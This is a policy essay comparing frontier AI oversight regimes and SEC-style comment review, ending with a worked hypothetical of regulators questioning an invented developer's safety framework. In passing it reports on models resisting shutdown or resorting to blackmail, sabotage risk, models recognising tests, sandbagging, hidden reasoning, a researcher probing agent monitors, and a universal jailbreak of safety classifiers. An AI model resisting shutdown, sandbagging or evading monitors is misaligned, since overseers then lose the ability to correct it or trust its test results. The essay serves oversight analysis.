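New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law.

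The main difference is that New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency Maria Vullo ran when she clashed with the NRA. This office, rather than the attorney general, will receive developers' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Large developers must register with the office and pay a share of its costs before they can develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York. They register by providing names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is weaker than a licence. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the fine for a missing or false registration at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a very small sum for a frontier developer.

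In PolicyRisk's summary of the amended law, the "assessments" are large developers' shares of the office's budget. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that the office would "assess" these developers and publish annual reports, which could easily be misread to mean that officials will grade frameworks.

The office's power to make rules matters more. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. The office could try to use this power to require written answers to questions about a framework, without new legislation.

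A developer might challenge such a rule in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's limits on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy that belonged to the legislature. The office could point to the act's stated purpose, to "create more transparency", in the text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. A rule that only required developers to explain what they had published would be easier to defend than one that required them to publish specific content.

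Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, which will require audits from 2028. Auditors have to ask questions, so Illinois developers will at least have to answer theirs.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has three powers over them:

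1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

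A request under Article 91 is more formal than an SEC comment. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office could use this power to ask Anthropic which baseline it uses for "significantly help", as long as it explained why it needed the answer to check compliance. Explaining this shouldn't be difficult, because nobody can judge whether Anthropic has assessed a risk properly without knowing what it compared the model with.

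Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also send the Office their full frameworks without being asked, within five business days of adopting or updating them. They also send a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Meta declined to sign the code, but Article 91 still applies to it.

The powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. It does not have to publish the requests or the replies. People can ask for EU documents, much as they requested SEC letters under FOIA before 2005, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

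A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe. But it knows that the officials questioning it could later have the model withdrawn, so its answers are less voluntary than they would be to a regulator that can only comment.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide the work of checking frameworks between two kinds of outsider.

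Each year, an auditor would report whether a "large" developer had substantially followed its framework and explain any material departure from it. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). This is a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges adequacy. The exchange between the two would go like this:

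1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary, with a list of deficiencies and recommended fixes.
2. Within 14 days, the developer replies in writing with what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

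This is very close to a round of SEC comments, but it ends with a verdict. A developer that didn't reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

However, the developer doesn't seem to have to follow the recommendations, since ignoring one isn't on the bill's list of violations. The bill lets an IVO keep its license after a model turns out to be unsafe if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives IVOs a good reason to put their concerns in writing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so some recommendations might become binding later.

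Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Under this unusual standard, a framework is adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models are equally likely to help someone start a pandemic, but one writes marketing emails and the other discovers new drugs. The drug model might pass while the email model fails. With a fixed limit, such as the one in Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case, both would get the same result. An IVO would therefore be doing merit review, which goes well beyond anything CorpFin's staff do. It would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and there is no agreed way to estimate either.

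Publication is the weakest part of the exchange. Readers would see the IVO's criticisms, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the developer's reply or the IVO's opinion of it. A developer could post its reply voluntarily, but probably wouldn't if it had a bad answer. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from FOIA. If officials think a developer has redacted too much of a report, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

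The developer also chooses its IVO. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, but an IVO whose largest client is OpenAI may still hesitate to call OpenAI's framework inadequate. SEC examiners don't face this conflict because the companies they review aren't their clients.

The bill gives the government itself only a small role in the questioning. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, see unredacted reports and set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would give reviewers standards that SB 53 lacks. Each large developer would have to name a person responsible for "receiving inquiries", but the bill would not create a general duty to answer them.

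### Who could stop a model under the bill?

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable after a new finding. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The IVO couldn't stop the model, but its questions, like CorpFin's, would carry more weight because they could lead to a referral.

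The bill would also limit informal pressure. No other official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic might have been able to challenge the administration's limits on its models. An official could still try to avoid the rule by citing a different reason.

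### Other federal proposals

Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. This differs greatly from the FAA-style regime that the Institute for Security and Technology says Anthropic supports.

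Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which relies on reports in the Washington Examiner. That is thin evidence for what his plan would involve. His Stop Rogue AI Act is a separate proposal that would have a federal standards body write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains.

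The newsletter opposes anything that could become a bottleneck. It warns that only a few IVOs will qualify, leading to long waits, and that a developer might fail without learning why. The first concern is reasonable, but a bad report from an IVO wouldn't by itself stop a release, and the IVO would have to list the deficiencies it found. Although the newsletter's writer is wary of regulators, its demand for written reasons is also a good argument for comment letters.

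In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published the outline that comes closest to requiring approval. MeriTalk reports that government and independent experts would test models continuously, and that independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing the models. The outline as reported doesn't specify what happens if a developer fails the audit. If that developer can't release the model, the auditor effectively has a veto.

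### What did the November elections change?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could return as its chair in January.

None of the federal proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

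Trahan is already rewriting her bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The July version bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in this area, and Trahan's office told Saxena that it would federalize the California, New York and Illinois laws. A comment process created by New York's new office would have a much better chance of surviving under the new version.

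Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. In September, Donald Trump dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation. If he vetoed a bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting. The Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so they would probably need a bill that a fair number of Republicans could accept.

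### Which comes nearest?

| Instrument | Who may question the framework? | Must the developer answer? | Is the exchange public? | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The attorney general, when investigating a violation | Only as part of an investigation or lawsuit | No regular exchange to publish | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Possibly the new office, if it makes a rule | Only if a rule requires it | Only if a rule requires it | Only for failing to register or pay |
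| EU AI Act | The AI Office | Yes, or risk a fine | No | Yes, the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Auditors and licensed IVOs | Yes, within 14 days of an IVO's report | The reports, with redactions, but not the reply | Yes, the Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | Text not public | Text not public | Yes, a federal judge |
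| Gottheimer's call | Government reviewers | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Cantwell's outline | Government testers and independent auditors | They must get the access they need | Undecided | Possibly, through audits before release |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to SEC filing review. It provides for written criticism, a mandatory written reply and some publication, and the developer can normally go ahead even if the IVO is not satisfied. Among laws already in force, the EU's is the closest because officials can require answers to their questions, though they do so in private and have much more power.

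The FRONTIER Act would need two additions. The first is a sentence requiring the developer to publish its 14-day reply and the IVO's opinion alongside the report, with the same redactions. The second would let the Under Secretary send questions directly to any large developer and require an answer. This would cover companies too small to need an IVO, and the questions would come from someone the developer hadn't hired.

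California would need more, but the text could still be short:

> The Office may send a large frontier developer written questions about the meaning of its framework or its compliance with it. The developer shall answer in writing within 20 business days. The Office shall publish the questions and answers, subject to redactions under this chapter.

Lawmakers would also have to make failure to answer a violation of SB 53, and they would probably want to give the job to an office with more AI expertise than one that mainly deals with disasters. The draft leaves out adequacy because compelled opinions raise a First Amendment problem.

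New York's office could try putting the same three sentences into a rule. Illinois could require its auditors to publish their questions along with the developers' answers.

The EU would only need a duty to publish, with exceptions for secrets and dangerous details. It might also want a lighter letter with no threat of a fine, so that officials could ask about an unclear sentence without appearing to open an investigation.

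Anthropic's evaluators would need a clear right to a written answer, and someone would have to publish it. In Cantwell's plan, the most important wording is on what happens after a failed audit. Her plan would be a demanding form of comment if the developer could release the model after publishing the auditor's objections and its own response, but a form of approval if the developer had to wait until the auditor was satisfied.

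## What have reviewers already asked frontier AI developers?

In 2026, SEC staff reviewed filings from two companies that train frontier models, Anthropic and SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns xAI), because both were selling shares to the public for the first time. The staff's job was to protect investors, so any questions about AI safety were incidental. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have asked developers about safety directly, but they have no legal power to require answers.

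### SpaceX's 56 comments

Since 2012, companies planning an IPO have been able to send the SEC a confidential draft registration statement and publish it later. SpaceX submitted its first draft on March 30, 2026. SEC staff replied with 56 comments on April 24, and SpaceX submitted a second draft on May 7, the date on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It filed publicly on May 20 and went public on June 12, after four rounds of review. The letters became public on July 13.

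SpaceX's first letter had 56 comments, which Usvyatsky and McKenna compare with a Deloitte sample of 50 recent IPOs, where the average was 22 and the highest was 45. But the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase got 55 in 2020, the catering company Aramark got 84 in 2013, and Alibaba got 86 in 2014. SpaceX combines rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI company, so staff had plenty to ask about even if they had no concerns about AI.

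Usvyatsky and McKenna have described the main subjects of the letters, partly in The National Law Review:

| Subject | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI business is a single operating segment | Accounts | SpaceX persuaded staff to leave it as one |
| How SpaceX records revenue | Accounts | Staff commented, and the disclosure changed |
| How long buildings and equipment will last | Accounts | SpaceX expanded the disclosure |
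| Income tax | Accounts | SpaceX expanded the disclosure |
| Monthly active users | User numbers | SpaceX said more about the figure but kept its own label for it |
| Shareholders' rights | Governance | SpaceX expanded the disclosure |
| Risk factors | Could include safety | SpaceX expanded the disclosure |

Four of the seven subjects concern accounting, one concerns user numbers, and only the risk factors could easily include a question about whether xAI's models are safe. The list doesn't prove that SEC staff ignored safety, because it covers only the subjects that two financial analysts found interesting, not all 56 comments. It does suggest what the staff spent most of their effort on.

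The question about equipment is typical. Suppose a company buys $12 billion of AI chips. If it assumes they will last four years, it records a cost of $3 billion a year. Assuming six years lowers that cost to $2 billion and raises its reported annual profit by $1 billion. An investor should know which assumption the company made, but it doesn't affect how anyone uses the chips.

### What SpaceX won

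SEC staff repeatedly asked why SpaceX didn't present its monthly active users as a key performance indicator, meaning a figure managers use to run the business. SpaceX replied that it gave the number for context and that management didn't use it to manage or evaluate the business. Staff accepted this. The unnamed company in Stout's example lost a similar argument about its cost of sales because its own internal reports undermined what it had told the staff.

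An AI developer could say the same thing about a safety test. If it published a model's score on a test of virology knowledge and an official asked what score would stop a release, the developer might reply that it publishes the score for context and that no score would stop a release. The official would have no further question, and readers would know that passing the test isn't a condition of release.

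SpaceX also won the argument with SEC staff over its AI segment. If staff had won, investors might have seen separate results for different parts of the AI business and learned which parts were losing money. SpaceX's public filing doesn't show that staff raised the issue.

In May, Usvyatsky and McKenna effectively tested how much outsiders can work out without the SEC's comment letters. They compared SpaceX's confidential draft with the public version and listed the changes that staff had probably asked for. The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) warned that investors couldn't be sure until the letters came out. Many of the guesses were right when checked against the released letters.

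The method missed comments that SpaceX had successfully resisted, because those left little or no trace in the text. It also couldn't identify the cause of some changes. For example, SpaceX had expanded its description of an agreement with Anthropic, but it might have done so because of recent business developments rather than a comment.

The public filing had more detail than the draft on provisions that send shareholders' disputes to arbitration. The Carlyle Group could not keep such a clause in 2012, but a company can now keep one and explain it more fully, which shows how much depends on the SEC's own policy.

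SOC Investment Group, one of the shareholders waiting for the letters, wanted to see whether SEC staff had asked about impairment testing, which is how a company checks whether an asset is still worth what its accounts say. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes the group's worry about "bad news" that the SEC knew about but investors didn't. Checking the letters for this is reasonable, even after the sale.

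### How a safety problem looks in a prospectus

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make large numbers of sexualized images, including pictures of nearly naked women and children. xAI said in January that it had added measures to block such requests. SpaceX mentioned the resulting investigations in its filing, including one by Ireland's data protection regulator. SpaceX warned that the consequences could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

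SpaceX included this warning without prompting from SEC staff, evidently because its own lawyers thought investors should know. The report appeared on April 24, the day staff sent their first letter, and SpaceX had submitted only its March draft by then.

The risk factor is good by the SEC's standards because it discloses that the loss has already happened once. But it describes what the images might cost SpaceX, while a woman whose photograph Grok had altered would want to know how the new block works, how often it fails and who checks it. SEC staff could ask about those details only to the extent that the answers would matter to someone buying shares.

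### Anthropic's unusual warning

Anthropic went much further in describing what its products might do, warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On September 29, 2026, CNBC asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins about the warning. He called it "an unusual type of disclosure" and said he hadn't seen one like it before. Asianet Newsable reports that he also said staff were handling the review and would ask "good questions" to get the disclosure they needed.

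At that point the public knew of the filing only from press reports about a draft. The prospectus became public on October 26, and Anthropic priced its shares on November 18. If the registration statement took effect that day, the letters can't appear until the minimum wait of 20 business days ends, around December 17. CorpFin's recent backlog may delay them further.

Until then, comparing the two versions can show what changed but not why. The reported draft had about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages. The public filing has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risk factors' share of the pages fell from about 31 percent to 28 percent, but that may mean nothing because the two totals may not cover the same parts of the document.

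Both versions contain the wording about existential risk and the warnings that a model might resist being shut down or resort to something like blackmail to keep itself running, so the review didn't lead Anthropic to remove its most alarming sentence. The 13 extra pages could have come from staff comments, events over the summer or cautious lawyers, and SpaceX's case shows how easy it is to guess wrong.

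The newsletter thezvi, whose writer follows AI safety closely, complained that Anthropic's public filing, with its ninety-three pages of risks, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling its models as a fairly ordinary one. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He is a demanding reader, and a company has good legal reasons to write this way. But his complaint is about emphasis, and SEC staff sometimes ask companies to move an important risk out of the middle of a long list.

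They could also ask whether a risk is still hypothetical. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned of models developing so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. An examiner could ask whether this has already happened, and whether Anthropic would delay a release if it did. The answer would matter to investors because a delay costs money, and to everyone else because a model released without adequate safeguards could cause harm.

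Companies have a strong incentive to answer that kind of question properly. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because Alphabet had kept referring readers to earlier warnings about possible security failures after discovering a real one. An AI developer runs the same risk if it describes something its model has already done as only a possibility.

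### Promises that lawyers have read

A company may be liable for a misleading prospectus, so it tends to describe its commitments more narrowly there than in a blog post. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to pace the development of frontier AI. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of the plan, including any slowdown, depends on other developers joining in.

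The prospectus also covers who controls the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors and is supposed to keep the company to its mission. But thezvi explains that a single "Class F" share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, however many shares Anthropic issues, and that the founders decide together how to vote it. The founders can overrule the trust if they have the support of employees, who hold their own special voting shares.

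Investors need this information to know how little their votes will count. An official reading Anthropic's safety framework would find it just as useful. If the framework says that the board oversees a decision to release a dangerous model, the official should then ask who can replace the board.

### Why investor materiality leaves a gap

SEC staff ask about a fact if it is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company.

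To see roughly what this test can miss, suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic's IPO implied. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models helps cause a catastrophe that kills a million people and bankrupts the company.

- **Investors** can lose everything they put in but no more. Their expected loss is $1.5 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $1.5 billion a year, which is 0.1 percent of the company's value.
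- **The public** loses a million lives. At $10 million a life, close to the figure American agencies use when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, that is $10 trillion, and the expected loss is $10 billion a year.

If the catastrophe killed ten million people instead, the public's expected loss would rise to $100 billion a year, but investors' expected loss would still be $1.5 billion. An investor could sensibly treat a 0.1 percent risk as minor in a company whose value might double or halve in a year. As the catastrophe gets larger, investor materiality becomes a worse guide to how much the public should know.

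The SEC's test is still useful for AI. In *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, Jia argues that it is broad enough to cover a frontier developer's main risks, including the chance that a failure in one model spreads to all the companies that have built products on it. The test does cover such a failure, because the developer would lose many customers. Large, diversified investors might also care about damage to the wider economy, but staff comments normally concern the company that is filing.

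Jia also describes a study by the AI Disclosures Project, a research group, of more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI from 2022 to 2025. Companies use this form to report important events between their regular reports. About two-thirds of the AI disclosures were positive, and the researchers found that companies underreported risks, model failures and changes to safety guardrails. Some imbalance is natural, since companies launch products more often than their products fail. But most of the filings were under a voluntary heading, so companies could largely decide what to report.

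The SEC could give them clearer instructions. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its effects on their operations and their consumer products. Jia suggests starting with staff guidance and moving later to firmer requirements, as the SEC did for cybersecurity. Staff published their first cybersecurity guidance in 2011, and the SEC added its own in 2018. Binding rules on reporting incidents followed in 2023, so at the same pace, AI guidance issued in 2026 would lead to a rule in 2038.

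Even a perfect disclosure might not help the people most at risk. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors who read this can protect themselves by demanding a lower price, but the people who might be hurt in such an incident don't have that option.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has done something much closer to a comment process for safety documents. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the chance that one of its models would secretly work against its users and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR read an unredacted copy, gave several rounds of feedback and then published its own review.

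METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of its argument. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and with another by an internal team, but it released the report as it stood instead of waiting to settle every point. This is very nearly comment without a veto, because readers could see both positions and Anthropic still published.

The report's timing was less impressive, because it described the risk from models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, and the company released a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the report came out.

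METR reviewed a second sabotage report in March 2026, this one on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again asked for better analysis. One of its main concerns was that the model might recognize when it was being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, good results may be weaker evidence than they seem of how it will behave in actual use. It takes a specialist to raise this kind of question about whether the evidence is adequate.

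METR was confident partly because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for several weeks without a major incident. That is real evidence, but a reviewer can rely on it only after the release.

A METR researcher also spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents inside the company. He found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. He could not have found them by reading the risk report, however carefully Anthropic had written it.

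### Who decides what METR may publish?

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model and its written reasoning, along with unusually direct answers to a checklist of questions about the model's development. One concern was whether training could have taught the model to hide its actual reasoning. METR couldn't verify the answers, but it could publish them and explain how much its conclusions depended on them.

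But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up before METR could publish it. METR rightly disclosed this condition, but readers still couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. SEC staff don't need a company's permission to publish their letters, although the company can request redactions.

METR also needs a developer's permission to conduct a review. Anthropic chose to invite a review of its sabotage reports and could stop doing so, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to invite one. The existing reviews therefore probably come from companies that expected to do fairly well.

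### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute mostly tests models and safeguards rather than commenting on documents. In 2025 it and its American counterpart tried to defeat the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave them access to early versions of the classifiers and to a model without the usual safeguards, so they could see which layer of protection had stopped an attack.

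The reviewers found several ways around Anthropic's safeguards, including a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on many different dangerous requests. Anthropic says this led it to redesign part of its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left similar ones possible. OpenAI gave the institute similar access to test its protections against biological misuse, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says it responded by making engineering fixes and further training its classifiers.

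Both accounts come from the developers, who prefer to describe problems they have fixed. Still, the changes they describe are much larger than an extra paragraph in a prospectus. A developer can give a vague answer to a vague question, but that is harder to do when officials have just demonstrated a working attack on its model.

The institute's tests can show that a safeguard fails, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the safeguard is good enough, since a better attacker might have succeeded. The tests also can't establish what a developer has promised to do.

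## How would a comment process for AI safety frameworks work?

Suppose Congress creates a small office that can send frontier developers written questions and publish the answers, but can't block a model. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an invented developer called Larkfield publishes a new version of its safety framework, which includes this sentence:

> We will not deploy a model above Cyber Level 3 unless safeguards are adequate.

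Larkfield defines Cyber Level 3 as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Because Larkfield hasn't explained what "adequate" means in its promise, it could keep the promise and still release almost anything.

### Four comments and a reply

Two examiners read the framework, and on March 15 the office sends Larkfield four comments:

1. Please tell us who decides whether safeguards are adequate, and what evidence that person must consider.
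2. Please explain whether "deploy" includes use by your own employees, or by AI agents working inside the company.
3. Please describe how your tests guard against understating what a model can do, whether because testers gave it too few attempts or because it did badly on purpose.
4. Please state whether you would ever release a model above this threshold without adequate safeguards, for example after a competitor had released a similar one. If so, who would approve the exception?

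An examiner could write all four without inside information, because the problems are well known. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the whole industry. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, such as use inside the company, among the five major challenges for its own approval scheme. The third comment partly concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability during a test.

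Larkfield's lawyers reply on March 29:

1. The chief executive decides, on the advice of a safety committee, after considering "all relevant evidence".
2. "Deploy" means release to customers.
3. Larkfield uses "industry-leading" methods and gives each model several attempts.
4. Larkfield "does not currently anticipate" making exceptions.

The second answer is the most useful, even though Larkfield has promised nothing new. Readers learn from it that Larkfield's staff could run a Level 3 model on the company's own computers for months without the safeguards. They might have assumed that the safeguards had to be in place before anyone used the model.

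The first answer is vague, but Larkfield has a reasonable excuse. Buhl and colleagues argue that very specific promises may be inappropriate for more capable future systems, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. They suggest that a developer can make a broader promise, such as that its safeguards will be sufficient, and support it with a safety case for each system. So the examiners should ask how Larkfield will show that whatever safeguards it uses are sufficient, rather than insist on a list of them.

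### A second round and two endings

On April 5 the office sends a shorter letter. It asks Larkfield to:

1. give an example of evidence that would lead the chief executive to find the safeguards inadequate
2. put its definition of "deploy" in the framework
3. state how many attempts testers give a model at each task, and with what tools
4. answer yes or no to whether the current text allows an exception.

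Larkfield replies a week later and deals with the first three comments properly. It will publish a safety case before releasing any Level 3 model. It will treat the safeguards as inadequate if outside testers can get past them within 100 hours, and it adds this definition to a revised framework, version 3.2. Testers will give the model ten attempts at each task, with the tools a skilled attacker would have, and will use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

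In the first ending, Larkfield also rules out exceptions and writes this into the framework. The office sends a closing letter:

> We have completed our review of version 3.2 of your framework. We considered whether readers can tell what Larkfield has committed to do. We did not check whether Larkfield keeps these commitments, or whether keeping them would make its models safe. This letter is not an approval of the framework or of any model.

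In the second ending, Larkfield declines to answer the fourth comment. The office ends its review and adds an entry to a public web page:

> **Larkfield, framework version 3.2.** Staff asked whether Larkfield may release a model above Cyber Level 3 without adequate safeguards, and who would approve the release. Larkfield declined to say, because it "cannot foresee every circumstance". The comment has been unresolved since March 15, 2027.

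The SEC's Item 1B lets the company decide whether an open comment is important enough to disclose, whereas in this process the office decides. Larkfield can add its own short statement beneath the entry. In both endings, Larkfield could legally have released the model at any time.

### What should trigger a review?

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews that happen ad hoc, at fixed intervals or after particular events. The office would need both fixed-interval and event-triggered reviews. A new or materially changed framework should trigger a review, as it did for Larkfield, and so should some new models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers publish a report when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than their earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a similarly or more capable earlier model. The same events could trigger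 a review by the office. The office should also review every framework at least once a year, so that a developer can't avoid questions by never changing its framework.

A developer could also try to avoid questions by constantly changing its text. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", which is sensible when the technology is changing, but each new version could give a developer an excuse to ignore comments on the last one. If Larkfield publishes version 3.3 without answering the fourth comment, the comment should stay on the public list until Larkfield answers it or removes the promise. If it removes the promise, the examiners should ask why.

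Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies to cover. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating frontier developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) likewise recommends targeting developers as a proxy for frontier models. This suits a comment process, since a framework covers a whole company. Anthropic's proposed test combines model and company criteria. It applies to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion.

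### Should staff test clarity, adherence or adequacy?

An examiner could take each of the four subjects much further:

| Subject | Clarity | Adherence | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Who decides, and on what evidence? | Did the chief executive see that evidence before the last release? | Should the person responsible for sales make this decision? |
| Internal use | Does "deploy" include it? | Who has used a Level 3 model inside the company? | Could a model do serious harm from inside the company? |
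| Tests | How many attempts does a model get? | Did testers run all ten? | Would ten attempts reveal a dangerous ability? |
| Exceptions | When does Larkfield allow them? | Has it ever made one? | Is a competitor's release a good enough reason? |

The office should require developers to answer questions about clarity and adherence but let them decline questions about adequacy, partly because compelling opinions is legally risky. It should still publish any adequacy questions it asks. But it shouldn't list a refusal as an unresolved comment, because readers would probably take the entry as an official finding that the safeguards are too weak.

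Staff can't confirm through comment letters that a developer follows its framework, but they can ask a named officer to sign a statement that it does. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, an earlier and weaker proposal, would have made developers confirm before each frontier release that they had implemented their framework. Someone with enforcement powers could then bring a case over a false statement.

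A clear answer can also help other people judge whether safeguards are adequate. The examiners asked Larkfield what would count as inadequate safeguards, but took no position on whether 100 hours of testing was enough. Once Larkfield has published the number, a security researcher can point out that a foreign intelligence service would be willing to spend 10,000 hours, which nobody could have argued in response to the word "adequate" alone.

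Examiners should probably start with questions about who makes decisions. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, a company that copied the best existing practice would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, against a median of 17%. Larkfield can therefore find good published examples of how to assign decisions, but fewer of how to set a safe limit.

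### How fast would the letters have to be?

SpaceX waited 25 days for its first letter from the SEC, which was fairly normal. An audit in the 1990s found that SEC staff met their 30-day target for about 88 percent of the registration statements they reviewed in full, and for about 98 percent of those they checked only for specific items.

Frontier developers may release models only weeks apart. If the office took 25 days for each letter and Larkfield took 20 business days for each reply, two rounds would last 106 days, and Larkfield could release several models in that time. In the example, the office took ten business days for its first letter and five for its second, and Larkfield replied just as quickly, so the exchange lasted 42 days. That is probably about as fast as people can do this work carefully. The 20 business days in the draft for California would work better as a maximum.

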